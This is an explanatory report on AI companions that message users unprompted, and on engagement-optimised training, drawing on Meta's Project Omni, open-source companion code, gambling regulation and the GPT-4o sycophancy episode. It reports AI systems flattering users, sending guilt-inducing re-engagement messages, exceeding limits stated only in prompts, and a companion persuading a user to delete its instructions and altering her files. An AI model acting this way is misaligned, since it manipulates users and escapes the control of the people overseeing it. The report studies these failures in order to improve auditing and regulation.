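# Unsolicited outreach by AI companions and limits on inducing engagement

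## What unsolicited outreach and inducement mean

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a business offers, or a person uses, for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Usually the user starts the conversation, but sometimes the software sends a message to the user's phone outside any conversation, one the user neither requested nor scheduled. This is unsolicited outreach. If the message is meant to bring back an absent user, it is also a re-engagement message. Gambling regulators already limit this kind of contact between betting companies and their customers, and some of their rules might carry over to companions.

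### Project Omni

In July 2025 Business Insider reported, from leaked documents, that Meta was training chatbots to message people first. Users create these chatbots in AI Studio, Meta's no-code tool for making custom bots, and talk to them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Alignerr, a data-labelling firm, worked on the training under the name Project Omni. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reproduces a sample message from Alignerr's guidelines. A film-themed character, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", opens with "I hope you're having a harmonious day!", asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks or composers, and offers recommendations for the next movie night. According to the guidelines, the project would provide value for users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

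Meta let a bot write unprompted only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. The bot could send one follow-up and had to stay silent if the user ignored it. Press accounts differ slightly on the 14-day window. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes it as the last 14 days, while BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* describes it as the 14 days after the user starts a conversation. Under either version, a person who has written nothing for more than two weeks gets no message.

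These limits rule out cold approaches and nagging. They protect heavy users much less, because someone who passes the five-message threshold every day qualifies for a follow-up whenever they pause. One short exchange about a film is enough to pass it. As reported, the limits also do not prevent another follow-up later, once the user has answered the last one.

The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* describes how freelancers at Alignerr used an internal Meta tool called SRT to simulate and grade the messages. Each message also had to be friendly and relevant, fit the character's personality and draw on earlier chats. Bots had to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them first. That exception is broad, because people often tell companions about such subjects. For example, a bot could follow up on a bereavement that the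 user had mentioned.

It is only partly clear what became of Omni. Meta confirmed the test to the news site TechCrunch but, according to The Decoder, would not tell Business Insider which features were already public. In October 2025 the company announced controls that would let parents turn off their children's one-on-one chats with AI characters, as the Associated Press (2025) reported. Meta has since restricted under-18s to Meta AI, its general assistant, and blocked them from AI Studio characters, according to its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. On 10 August 2026, the company added a notice to its original announcement of AI Studio, Meta (2024), saying that people can no longer create characters or edit old ones because it is moving its effort to products built on a newer model, Muse Spark. Existing characters and chats stay active. The notice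 does not mention follow-up messages, so it is unclear whether the surviving characters send them.

### Four kinds of contact

It helps to sort a companion's messages by the reason for sending them, because a rule that treated them all alike would also forbid pill reminders.

If a user asks her companion to remind her to take her tablets at eight each evening, that reminder is not unsolicited outreach. A service notice tells the user something they need to know about the product or their account. For example, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Meta planned to start notifying people on 7 October 2025 that it would use their conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see. A useful suggestion gives the user a new and relevant fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television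 the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Some messages have no reason except the relationship. For example, a companion writes "I was thinking of you" when the user has asked for nothing and there is no event, such as a price drop, to report.

This relationship message, "Thinking of you," is the hard case, partly because it refers to nothing outside the relationship that an auditor could check. She can compare the pill reminder with the user's instruction, the notice with the change in policy, and the refund with the price of the television. The message is also doubtful if taken literally, since it may have been triggered only by a timer or a scheduling rule in the code of the operator (the business that provides the companion).

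A message's wording doesn't show its purpose either. The Maestro's message offers film recommendations, so it resembles a useful suggestion, but no new release prompted it, and it would restart the chat just as well without the offer. Alignerr's guidelines named value for users and retention together, and a single text can serve both. One rough test is whether the same words would be useful from a stranger. The refund is worth $300 whoever points it out, but "thinking of you" from an unknown number would be confusing at best.

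The value of a relationship message, like that of a postcard, depends on who sends it, and some people want such messages. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Optional Proactive Messages from ChatGPT*, a user asked for a setting that would let ChatGPT send greetings, ask how things are going and follow up on earlier conversations. The user suggested it for people who want a long-term companion, and wanted it off by default, leaving users to switch it on themselves. One post can't establish how many people share the wish, but it does show that a flat ban would block messages that at least one person would welcome.

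Some messages are hard to classify. "How did the interview go?" has a specific reason behind it, because the user mentioned the date, and many people would be glad to get it. But it can only lead to a conversation with the companion, so for the purpose of setting limits it belongs with "thinking of you". A suggestion, such as a message about the television's price, may be a sales pitch if the operator earns a commission on the sale, even if the price is accurate.

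### How companion businesses earn money from use

Subscriptions and advertising both tie an operator's income to use, but in different ways. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for a thousand messages as for ten, while heavy use raises the operator's computing costs. A subscriber who stops opening the app, however, will probably cancel, and the operator will lose the fee. An operator that relies on subscriptions therefore gains more from return visits than from long ones, and re-engagement messages are designed to prompt those returns.

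Advertising gives companies a financial incentive for both unsolicited outreach and inducement. Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to decide which ads and recommendations appear in a person's feed, and Roytburg reported that the only way to opt out was not to use the assistant. Meta told her that no ads would appear inside the chats, but each conversation still adds to what the company knows when it picks ads elsewhere. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the change probably strengthens Meta's financial incentive to keep people chatting, and she called optimising for engagement "one of the vectors for harm". Bender was predicting from incentives and had no data on what Meta's chatbots then did.

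Press coverage of Omni supported the same point with a much larger number, Meta's revenue forecast for generative AI, but that forecast gives almost no idea of what a follow-up message from a film bot is worth to the company. In court documents unsealed in April 2025, Meta forecast $2 billion to $3 billion from generative AI that year and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. Engadget argued that only consistent use of the tools would make such sums possible, but SiliconANGLE notes that most of the money was to come from revenue-sharing agreements with companies that use Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

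In explaining what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". This is plainly right for an assistant that books a doctor's appointment. It is harder to apply to a companion, because users come to talk, and a short visit might mean either that the conversation helped or that it was dull.

### Assistants that write first

The companion companies Character.AI and Replika already let their bots open conversations by the time Meta tested Omni, according to BusinessGhana. General assistants have since begun to contact users first too. In September 2025 OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) describes how Pulse does research on its own and then delivers personal updates based on the user's chats and feedback and any email or calendar the user connects.

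A year later both OpenAI and Meta launched agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has opened to them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI first offered Dots in September 2026 to people on its $100-a-month plan, and on 2 December extended them to the $20 plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Her article gives no number of users.

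Meta's agent, Muse, also dates from September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that remembers what matters to a person, makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the person closes the app, and comes back when something changes or it needs approval. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

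The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt and more than 4 million used it in any way. So perhaps a million people a week used Muse without asking it for anything. They may only have opened the app to look around, but one would also expect this pattern from a product that contacts users first.

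Whether Dots and Muse count as companions depends on how a person uses them. OpenAI's and Meta's examples are mostly errands, and the unprompted ones are useful suggestions, such as a grocery list from a saved recipe or a menu for a dinner party. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that users can give Muse a name and an avatar and choose how it communicates, and Meta says that talking to it works just like messaging another person. Someone could easily come to use it for company. A limit on relationship messages would cover that use however the product is labeled, while a limit only on products sold as companions would not.

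Muse also has a different revenue model. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its ad systems. It plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta's chief executive expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). A fee on sales gives the operator a reason to prompt users to spend, whether or not they chat for long first.

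### The gambling vocabulary

In gambling regulation, an inducement is an offer or message meant to make someone start, resume or increase gambling. The standard example is a free bet that an operator emails to a customer whose account has been idle for a month. The bet has a cash value, which a regulator can cap or ban. The term also applies to AI companions, but a companion's inducement may consist only of affection or curiosity, expressed in the same voice and chat window as everything else the companion writes.

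Direct marketing is promotion addressed to a particular person by email, text message, phone call or app notification, unlike a poster, which anyone may see. A regulator can require the recipient's consent because the promotion is addressed to them, and the detailed gambling rules build on this.

Self-exclusion is a person's binding request to be refused a service and its marketing for a set period. The operator must turn the person away, and the person can't cancel the request in a moment of temptation, which is why they make it in advance. Deleting an app does not have this effect, because the person can reinstall it a minute later and may still receive email through their account.

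Indicators of harm (some regulators call them markers) are behaviour or statements that suggest gambling is hurting someone, such as deposits that rise week after week, immediate attempts to win back losses, playing through the night, or telling customer service about debt. An operator that sees them may have to intervene or stop marketing to the customer. The equivalent for a companion would be a vulnerability flag, which marks an account when the user's behaviour or disclosures suggest a risk of harm. Companion operators hold far more intimate evidence than bookmakers do, but it is much less clear which parts of it indicate harm.

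The licence gives these tools their force. In Great Britain, a business may not offer gambling without a licence from the regulator, the Gambling Commission, and an operator that breaches the licence conditions risks a fine or the loss of its licence. Companion products developed without any such licensing requirement.

Gambling rules once dealt mainly with games and premises, such as who could run a casino, whether the wheel was fair, and how much a machine could take on each play. Those rules suit customers who have to visit in person. Online accounts gave operators a record of every bet and a way to reach customers at home, at any hour, with offers based on that record. Since a small share of customers supplies a large share of the revenue, marketing that favours the most valuable customers will tend to favour people who are losing more than they can afford, even if nobody at the company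 intends it. Operators also send win-back offers to customers who have stopped betting, including people who are trying to quit. Making the games fairer does not help these people, because they are not playing when the offer arrives, so regulators began to restrict the contact as well.

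## Tracing how a companion decides to make contact

Anyone who wants to restrict a companion's messages, as gambling regulators restrict win-back offers, has to know where in the software a restriction could act. The wording of a message does not show this, so an auditor has to trace the message through five steps: what triggers the system, what information it has about the user, whether program code or a prompted model decides to send, what the model writes, and what changes if the user refuses. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of software that offers help unasked, divides the process similarly, into estimating the user's state, deciding whether to intervene, building the action and adapting to feedback. Companions need a separate step for the trigger because it is often the user's absence.

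The most detailed evidence on these steps comes from open-source software. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code, prompts and documentation of twelve projects. Four are companions (Miru, N.E.K.O, pulse and Psycheros), four are assistants (GAIA, Leon, OpenClaw and Sentient), and one, Letta Code, is presented as both. The other three are components that developers attach to a larger system. One of these, dylan-heartbeat, adds timed wake-ups to an existing companion chat. The assistants are included for contrast because they use the same kinds of memory, timers and messaging as the companions, so differences between the groups probably come from what the developers wanted the product to be.

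The researchers read the code without running it. They can show that a program blocks messages at night, or that a prompt includes an instruction to keep quiet, but not how often a model follows that instruction. They picked the twelve projects from 93 eligible ones for contrast, so the sample shows which designs exist but not how common each one is. The study did not cover closed-source commercial companions, which may work differently.

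However, one small commercial operator has described its own system. WaifuStack's *Proactive AI* explains, with code excerpts, how the characters in Suzune, a Telegram companion bot, start conversations with users. Suzune has hundreds of users, and all the figures come from the operator.

### What wakes the model

A language model produces nothing until a program calls it, so a companion can write first only if some program calls the model while the user is away. A heartbeat is a timer that triggers such calls. At each beat, the program sends the model a prompt, often with the time and some recent history, then handles the response. In OpenClaw, the standard prompt includes an instruction to read a short checklist if the user has written one, according to documentation the project published under its earlier name, Clawdbot.

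The dylan-heartbeat component adds a silence threshold, waking the model only once a set time has passed since the user's last message. Suzune has two such thresholds, so a character may write after eight hours without contact, or one to three hours after a lively chat breaks off. Other triggers are events. Psycheros, for example, accepts a changed file or a signal from another online service.

A silence threshold selects people because they have left, so a lot depends on how the prompt frames their absence. Miru's prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. While the app runs, variables for the character's mood and the user's estimated mood also shift as the gap grows. In pulse, the elapsed time is used to stop the model from answering a days-old message as if the conversation had only paused. The assistants mostly use idle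 time to schedule maintenance.

molroo's commercial engine for companion characters goes further than Miru. According to its documentation, *Proactive behavior*, a character's urge to make contact grows the longer the user is away and depends on the character's "attachment style". An anxious character writes much sooner than a secure one, and with more urgency. The feature is off by default, but when a developer turns it on, a personality setting partly controls how often the product contacts people. An auditor who asks only about notification settings would miss this.

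An operator's own software can invent the event that triggers a message. Suzune has a "game master" program that might announce that a new café has opened near the school in the story and instruct a character to tell the user about it excitedly. This counts as an event trigger, as a fall in the price of a television would, but the café exists only in the product, and the operator can create another such event at any time.

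### What the model knows about the user

The second step is to find out what goes into the prompt when the companion wakes. Feng and colleagues found that some systems store what the user said, while others also store what the system concluded. GAIA's prompts instruct the model to treat only the user's own statements as evidence, so that it does not take the assistant's guesses as facts. Miru's prompts instruct the model to record its impressions of the user's emotional triggers, habits and growing familiarity. The user never confirms these impressions, and a message based on a wrong one will look just as familiar and attentive as a message based on a right one.

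The most important fact Suzune stores is the user's "affinity" with each character, scored up to 10. A character can write to an absent user only if the score is at least 6. At 8 or more, the user needs to have been silent for only four hours instead of eight. WaifuStack reasons that a best friend texts sooner than a coworker. The rule also means that the people most attached to a character hear from it soonest, much as a bookmaker's most valuable customers get the most offers.

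The affinity rule also undermines WaifuStack's main claim about results, that users who receive these messages have three times the 30-day retention of those who don't. The messages go only to users who already have a strong tie to the companion, and those users would probably have stayed longer anyway.

A companion may still be able to use a memory after it is deleted. Both pulse and GAIA keep outdated facts alongside current ones, and Leon marks a record as deleted but removes it permanently only after a retention period. In Ombre-Brain, a memory component for companions, memories fade according to a formula, and emotionally intense ones fade more slowly. The formula would therefore tend to keep a memory of a divorce, even though the user might want the companion to drop the subject. An auditor should check whether outdated, deleted or unwanted memories can still enter the prompt that produces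 outreach.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Once the model is running, the system has to determine whether to send a message. A limit in code is a condition that the program tests, such as not sending between midnight and seven, and the model's output cannot override it. A limit can also be written into the prompt as an instruction to hold back, which works only when the model complies.

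Feng and colleagues found both kinds among companions and assistants. In Miru, the model can propose a message, but the program then checks, among other things, whether the user has been active recently, and can block it. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours. GAIA relies on its prompt in one important case. If a background run starts by mistake, the prompt has an instruction for the model to stop without notifying the user, but the code doesn't enforce this.

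Research on coding agents suggests that it matters whether a program enforces a limit or the instructions merely state it. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared coding agents run by a program that capped their work with agents given similar limits only as instructions. The agents with only instructions often exceeded their limits, once running 67 iterations when the limit was 30. The comparison covers just eight runs with the program and three without, and what keeps a coding agent working differs from what leads a companion to send a greeting. It still shows that a capable model can exceed an explicit numerical limit in its instructions.

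Developers also leave rules in prompts when they could easily have put them in code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined the constraints that programs place on their calls to language models. Programs enforced 78% of the constraints overall, but 67% of those that developers placed in the prompt had no check afterwards. Of these unchecked constraints, 268 concerned simple features of form, such as the length of a list.

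*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this the "Pretty Please" approach and advises against it wherever a rule has a concrete definition and a program could test it. Caps on the number of messages, quiet hours and requests to stop all qualify. "Don't make the user feel guilty" doesn't, because no simple condition captures guilt. For rules like this, an operator can have a second model check each draft, though it will miss some violations. Suzune's prompt for follow-ups tells the model not to ask where users went or "guilt them". A stronger model then rewrites the drafts for proactive messages, but the rewriting prompt that WaifuStack prints covers voice, length and naturalness and doesn't include a check for guilt.

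Suzune combines the two kinds of limit. Code enforces the affinity score, the quiet hours, and a cap of four messages a day to absent users, at most one from each character. A model then decides whether the character would "naturally" write, and returns a skip marker if not. WaifuStack reports that the model skips 40% to 60% of the contacts the code would allow, and considers this the most important part of the design.

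However, a decision to skip applies only to that check. The operator doesn't say how often the checks run, and its record of past contact doesn't include skips. If the model skipped half the time and each decision were independent, the chance of a message within four checks would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The decisions are surely not independent, since the model sees much the same context each time, but an auditor still needs to know how many checks run each day. Under the same assumption of independence, a model that wrongly sends a message on 5% of checks would do so at least once in ten checks about 40% of the time.

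Users cannot tell from the conversation which kind of limit they have, and even people who built the system may describe its decisions as the companion's own. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified companions. Nine described theirs as romantic partners. One participant had set up a timer that woke her companion. After one wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had once said she regretted not attending, and this moved her. She knew that she had programmed the wake-up, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

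That is a fair description of the design, in which code prompts the model at certain moments and the model decides what to do. But it makes it easy to overlook that a developer chose to leave the decision open. The ten interviewees came from one social media platform, and nobody verified their set-ups, so the interviews can't show how common the feeling is.

They do reveal another weakness of limits in prompts, since a companion can talk its user out of them. One participant deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, at her companion's "strong suggestion". Another learned to prefer limits set in code, and made her companion's access read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. WaifuStack similarly says it learned the need for quiet hours "the hard way", citing a user who got a message at 4 a.m.

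### One absent afternoon in two designs

Suppose a user tells her companion at one o'clock that she has a busy afternoon, says goodbye, and doesn't come back until six.

The companion program N.E.K.O runs a set of checks before it starts any unprompted contact. One check stops the process during the silence after a goodbye, so no message is sent, whatever the model would have written.

If the companion runs on dylan-heartbeat with a threshold of two hours, the program prompts the model at about three with the conversation history. The model may write to the user, write a diary entry or do nothing. To do nothing, it must output the marker NO_ACTION. The program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone, and nobody reviews it first. So if the model wrote "She's busy, I'll leave her alone" but left out the marker, the user would receive that sentence during her meeting.

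In N.E.K.O, an unwanted message at three o'clock would mean that the developer's checks had missed a situation, perhaps one where the user closed the app without saying goodbye. The developer can add a condition for that case and test it. In dylan-heartbeat, the same message may not be a malfunction, because the program sends unless the model stops it. Rewording the prompt might make such messages rarer, but the proper fix is to reverse the default so that the program sends only when the model outputs an explicit instruction to send, as Feng and colleagues recommend. Garbled or incomplete output would then result in no message.

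A third kind of failure would occur if one of GAIA's mistaken background runs notified the user. The model would have failed to follow its instructions, and the developer would need to move the rule from those instructions into code.

Developers can easily make sending the default by accident. In the code that WaifuStack shows, Suzune drops a message only if the model's reply is exactly the skip marker, so if the model added "still angry with him" after the marker, the reply would go on to the drafting stage. OpenClaw's documentation describes a more forgiving check for an assistant. The model replies HEARTBEAT_OK when it has nothing to report, and a setting controls how much text can follow the marker before the program delivers the reply.

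### What the model writes

The assistants need a practical reason to message the user. Sentient uses a model to decide whether a suggestion is worth sending, based on the timing, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions. GAIA's instructions allow it to act on its own for reminders and tracked tasks, but not for plans that the user only mentioned. The companions can message the user without a task. Under Miru's prompt, the model may send a casual hello just because the user has been quiet for a long time or has not replied to its last message, and N.E.K.O invites the user to play mini-games.

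Companions also write about their own time. At each heartbeat, pulse offers the model a choice of exploration, creation, outreach or rest. Even if the model chooses rest, the program saves the interval as an episode with a short note and passes it to later heartbeats. The companion may then tell the user about its afternoon. During the same hours, Sentient may run a model to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in the user's file, which is technically similar work but doesn't produce anything to chat about.

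Commercial products sell this as a feature. *Nomi.AI*, a guide to the companion app by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes an optional setting in which the companion might "carry out an activity" while the user is away and then send a message about it. Suzune's follow-ups are "life updates", such as having made terrible coffee. According to WaifuStack, nearly 80% of these get a reply, compared with about 40% of messages to people who have been away for hours, but the people who received life updates had been chatting shortly before.

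An auditor can check such claims against the system's records. The companion that looked up the school did call a search tool, and a log could show when, but no log could confirm the coffee. Users of a role-play bot presumably know that such events are invented, and some enjoy them. But an operator whose companion can invent events always has a reason to send a message, so a rule that permits contact only when there is news would have to specify whether fictional news counts.

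It also matters whether the system ever uses what it writes, because a diary can shape later messages only if it goes into later prompts. The diary entries in dylan-heartbeat record occasions when the model chose not to message the user, but the researchers found no code that feeds them back to the model.

### What a refusal changes

N.E.K.O, Leon and GAIA handle a user's refusal differently. When a user turns down a mini-game in N.E.K.O, the code waits longer before the next invitation, but this delay is temporary and applies only to games. Leon can produce a more lasting change. If a model judges that the user's reply was a refusal, the program makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them. The model may misjudge an ambiguous reply such as "maybe later". GAIA relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, so a refusal lasts only as long as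 the model follows that instruction.

Miru stores the user's responses to earlier outreach in the records that describe the relationship. This is the most troubling of the four, because Miru then treats a request about messages as evidence of how close the relationship is. The model may later interpret the request as a reason to give the user space, or as a sign of coldness that calls for a gentle greeting. The researchers found no code that shows the stored note to the user, who would therefore have no way to correct it.

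Suzune's published record lists the messages each character has sent and the time of the last interaction, but it has no place to record a refusal, and WaifuStack describes no rule for what happens when someone asks a character to stop. The published settings don't treat continued silence as a refusal either. They specify a minimum absence but no maximum, so a person who has quit for good could remain eligible for messages every day, unless her affinity scores fall or the model keeps skipping. Meta's rule for Project Omni was stricter in this respect, since it allowed only one follow-up if the user didn't reply.

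A program most reliably honors a user's refusal of contact when it stores the refusal as a rule, with a date and a scope, and checks that rule before sending any message. Gambling and email marketing firms keep such rules in a suppression list, which records the people the system must not contact. The check has to run after every trigger, or a request that stops one trigger, such as the heartbeat, may not stop another, such as the game master.

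### What to request from a company

Operators publish very little about how their companions decide to make contact. Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications* tells users that, once they switch notifications on, messages will arrive "throughout the day", including check-ins and follow-ups to past conversations. It gives no trigger, cap or rule for refusals. Kindroid advertises on Apple's App Store that its companions can send messages, voice notes or selfies, or even call, and that "you decide when and how often". This may not be a firm control, because the frequency setting could be a limit in code or just a line in the prompt, and the advertisement doesn't specify which.

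An auditor would therefore have to ask for dated versions of internal records, because a company can change a prompt in a minute.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Trigger rules, including timers, silence thresholds and event sources | Whether absence alone sets off contact, and how often the model wakes |
| Every prompt in the outreach process | What meaning the model is to give to silence, and which limits are only requests |
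| The code that handles the model's output | Whether the system sends by default, and what it does with garbled text |
| A log of wakes, including those that ended in silence | How often restraint came from code and how often from the model |
| A send log with time, trigger, text and the stored facts in the prompt | Whether caps and quiet hours held, and whether deleted or inferred facts were in use |
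| The suppression list, with dates and reasons | Whether refusals became binding rules |
| Complaints and incident reports | Which limits the operator added only after something went wrong |
| Guidelines and scores from message reviewers | What the operator counted as a good message |

Meta must have some records of the last kind, since contractors graded simulated messages for Omni. Developers may also use such scores in training or to choose between candidate messages.

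The simplest useful test is for the auditor to search the send log for messages sent to people after they were added to the suppression list. She should then do the same for people who refused in conversation, because a system like Miru might never have added them to the list. She can also use test accounts to check what reading the code doesn't show. She says goodbye from one account, says "stop" from another, deletes a painful memory from a third, and waits to see what messages arrive.

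Tracing a decision to make contact depends on how long the operator keeps its records. Suzune deletes its contact history after seven days, which is long enough to enforce a daily cap but too short to investigate a complaint about last month. Keeping everything would put users' privacy at risk, because a companion's logs contain some of the most private things people write. An auditor could answer most of her questions from the times, triggers and results of each check, and could read the text of a small sample.

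Users need access too, though not to everything. Feng and colleagues interviewed one woman who set up email for her companion partly so that she would not have to read its letters to pen pals, and another who rarely interfered with what hers wrote in its diaries. The researchers interpret this restraint as respect. They propose that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves and actions with effects outside the relationship, such as purchases or public posts. A refusal stored in a relationship file would count as a record about the user.

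People who build their own companions may have no company to ask. Six of the ten participants had no programming experience before they started, and such beginners are likely to keep many of the defaults of whatever framework they copy. The researchers therefore address their recommendations to framework developers as well as regulators. They ask for refusals stored as rules, read-only modes, confirmation before each consequential action, and messages that are sent only if the model affirmatively decides to send them.

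## Choosing training objectives that do not reward pulling users back

Prompts and program checks only partly determine what a companion writes to an absent user. The developer has also trained the model to prefer some replies to others, may use a separate algorithm to choose which message to send and when, and compares versions of the product before releasing one. Each of these steps needs a measure of success. Measures that rise with use, such as return rate, session length and message count, are engagement objectives, and they can favour guilt-laden messages even though nobody asked for them.

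### Training replies on how long people talk

Microsoft built XiaoIce, a companion it launched in China in 2014, around an objective of this kind. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) evaluates it by expected conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a session ends. The paper treats a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, the system observes the state of the dialogue, picks a reply or a skill (such as recommending songs), and receives a reward that depends on the user's response. The aim was to make these choices in the way that maximizes expected turns per session, and XiaoIce reached an average of 23.

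A chatbot can easily lengthen a session by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged session length over conversations from millions of users, typically across one to six months. They argued that over that time, bland replies drive people away, while skills that finish a task quickly build trust, even though they shorten the current session.

That argument works against boring tricks, but it does not help a user who becomes dependent, because six months of long daily sessions would count as a success. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports a single session of 7,151 turns that lasted more than 29 hours, and treats such long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Nobody could tell from the turn count alone whether the user was enjoying themselves or in trouble.

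Turns per session alone, though, would not reward outreach. If a re-engagement message brings back someone who writes three lines and leaves, the average falls. But Microsoft also tracked the number of active users, which the same message would raise.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tried directly to increase user retention with a reward model. A reward model is trained to score outputs, and its scores help to select another model's replies or to train that model. Developers often pay people to rank replies as training data for the reward model. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, instead took their labels from users' behaviour. One label counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it. Another counted a reply as good unless the user pressed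 the button to request a different one.

The reward model, a version of GPT-2, learned to estimate the probability that a reply would earn the label, given the conversation so far. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, so the whole effect came from choosing among replies it could already produce.

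The researchers gave each group of new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

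These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 people in the comparison group were still active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 13.

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so this ranking is likely but not certain. It matters for drafting rules because a ban on training for session length would have allowed the label that apparently did more to bring people back. That label also looks like ordinary quality control and may mostly have been that, since people return to a chatbot that gives fewer bad answers. The trial cannot distinguish returning for better answers from compulsive use, because it measured conversation length, retries and retention but not how users fared outside the app.

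### How a bandit picks the notification

An operator can also leave the model alone and optimise the choice of message. The usual tool is a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine. Duolingo, the language-learning company, explains it with a room full of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player with a bag of tokens tries many of them, keeps a tally, and gradually moves to the ones that pay best. In Duolingo's system the machines are prewritten practice reminders and the payout is a completed lesson. The company used to pick reminders at random. The bandit works roughly like this:

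1. The program removes reminders that do not apply to the learner that day. Some refer to a bet on the learner's streak (an unbroken run of daily practice), and others make sense only on Mondays.
2. It looks up a score for each remaining reminder. The score reflects how many people completed a lesson after receiving it, compared with similar people who received a different one. Without that comparison, reminders aimed at keen learners would look better than they are, because keen learners practise anyway.
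3. It lowers the score of any reminder the learner has seen recently, since messages lose their force with repetition. The reduction fades over time, along the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary.
4. It sends one reminder, usually a high scorer but sometimes a less proven one, so that it goes on learning.
5. It records whether the learner responded, and the result changes later scores. The data that Duolingo released to researchers mark a success only if it came within two hours.

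Duolingo analysed about 200 million reminders to build its bandit algorithm. *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits* (Boykis, 2022) reports that the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by more than 2%. Duolingo made these small gains over reminders it had already improved through years of testing.

The five steps do not include checking why a message works. Boykis, a machine-learning engineer who was learning Italian, often got one reminder that made her feel "super guilty every time". If guilt gets users to complete lessons, the bandit will send guilt-inducing reminders more often without any employee deciding that it should. Someone at Duolingo could at least read the pool of reminders and remove that one, which isn't possible when a companion writes a new message for each user.

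Boykis still wanted the reminders. She forgets her Italian when she stops practising, so Duolingo's interest in her return matches a goal of her own. Some companion users have a similar goal, such as those who have asked for help with an exercise plan. When a user has only ever come for company, it is less clear what goal a message serves.

Duolingo describes an algorithm that looks for the best reminder to send each day, without the option of sending nothing. Other systems do have that option. *Is now a good time?*, by O’Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes using reinforcement learning at Twitter to decide when to send a notification, because too many lead people to switch notifications off. The method improved retention in a live experiment. Yan’s *Push Notifications* warns that most recommendation systems over-optimise immediate responses to the detriment of long-term satisfaction. Optimising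 over a longer horizon helps with that, but it corrects only the mistakes that eventually make people leave.

Meta (2022) described a related method for Instagram. Its model identifies very active users who would probably see the content anyway, and the company sends them fewer daily digests. This spares people pointless messages, but the same approach is worrying in a companion. An operator that sends messages only where they change behaviour would skip users who return on their own and write to those who would otherwise stay away, including anyone trying to stop.

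### Tests that decide which version ships

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Lessons From The Green Owl*, an account of four years at Duolingo, describes how these tests guided launches there. A change shipped only if it was neutral or positive on most tracked metrics, and over time this worked like a ratchet. A companion operator with the same rule could end up with a product shaped by engagement even if it never trained a model to increase engagement, because it would reject versions that lowered its engagement metrics.

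In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

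Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates for the update on some users. Those users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they had it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it completed the release of HH on 25 April because the people who had tried it liked it. Three days later it began to withdraw the update and return to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

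As far as the published accounts show, users' ratings influenced training, while OpenAI used return rate to help choose among models it had already trained. A rule that covered only training data would not have applied to this use of return rate.

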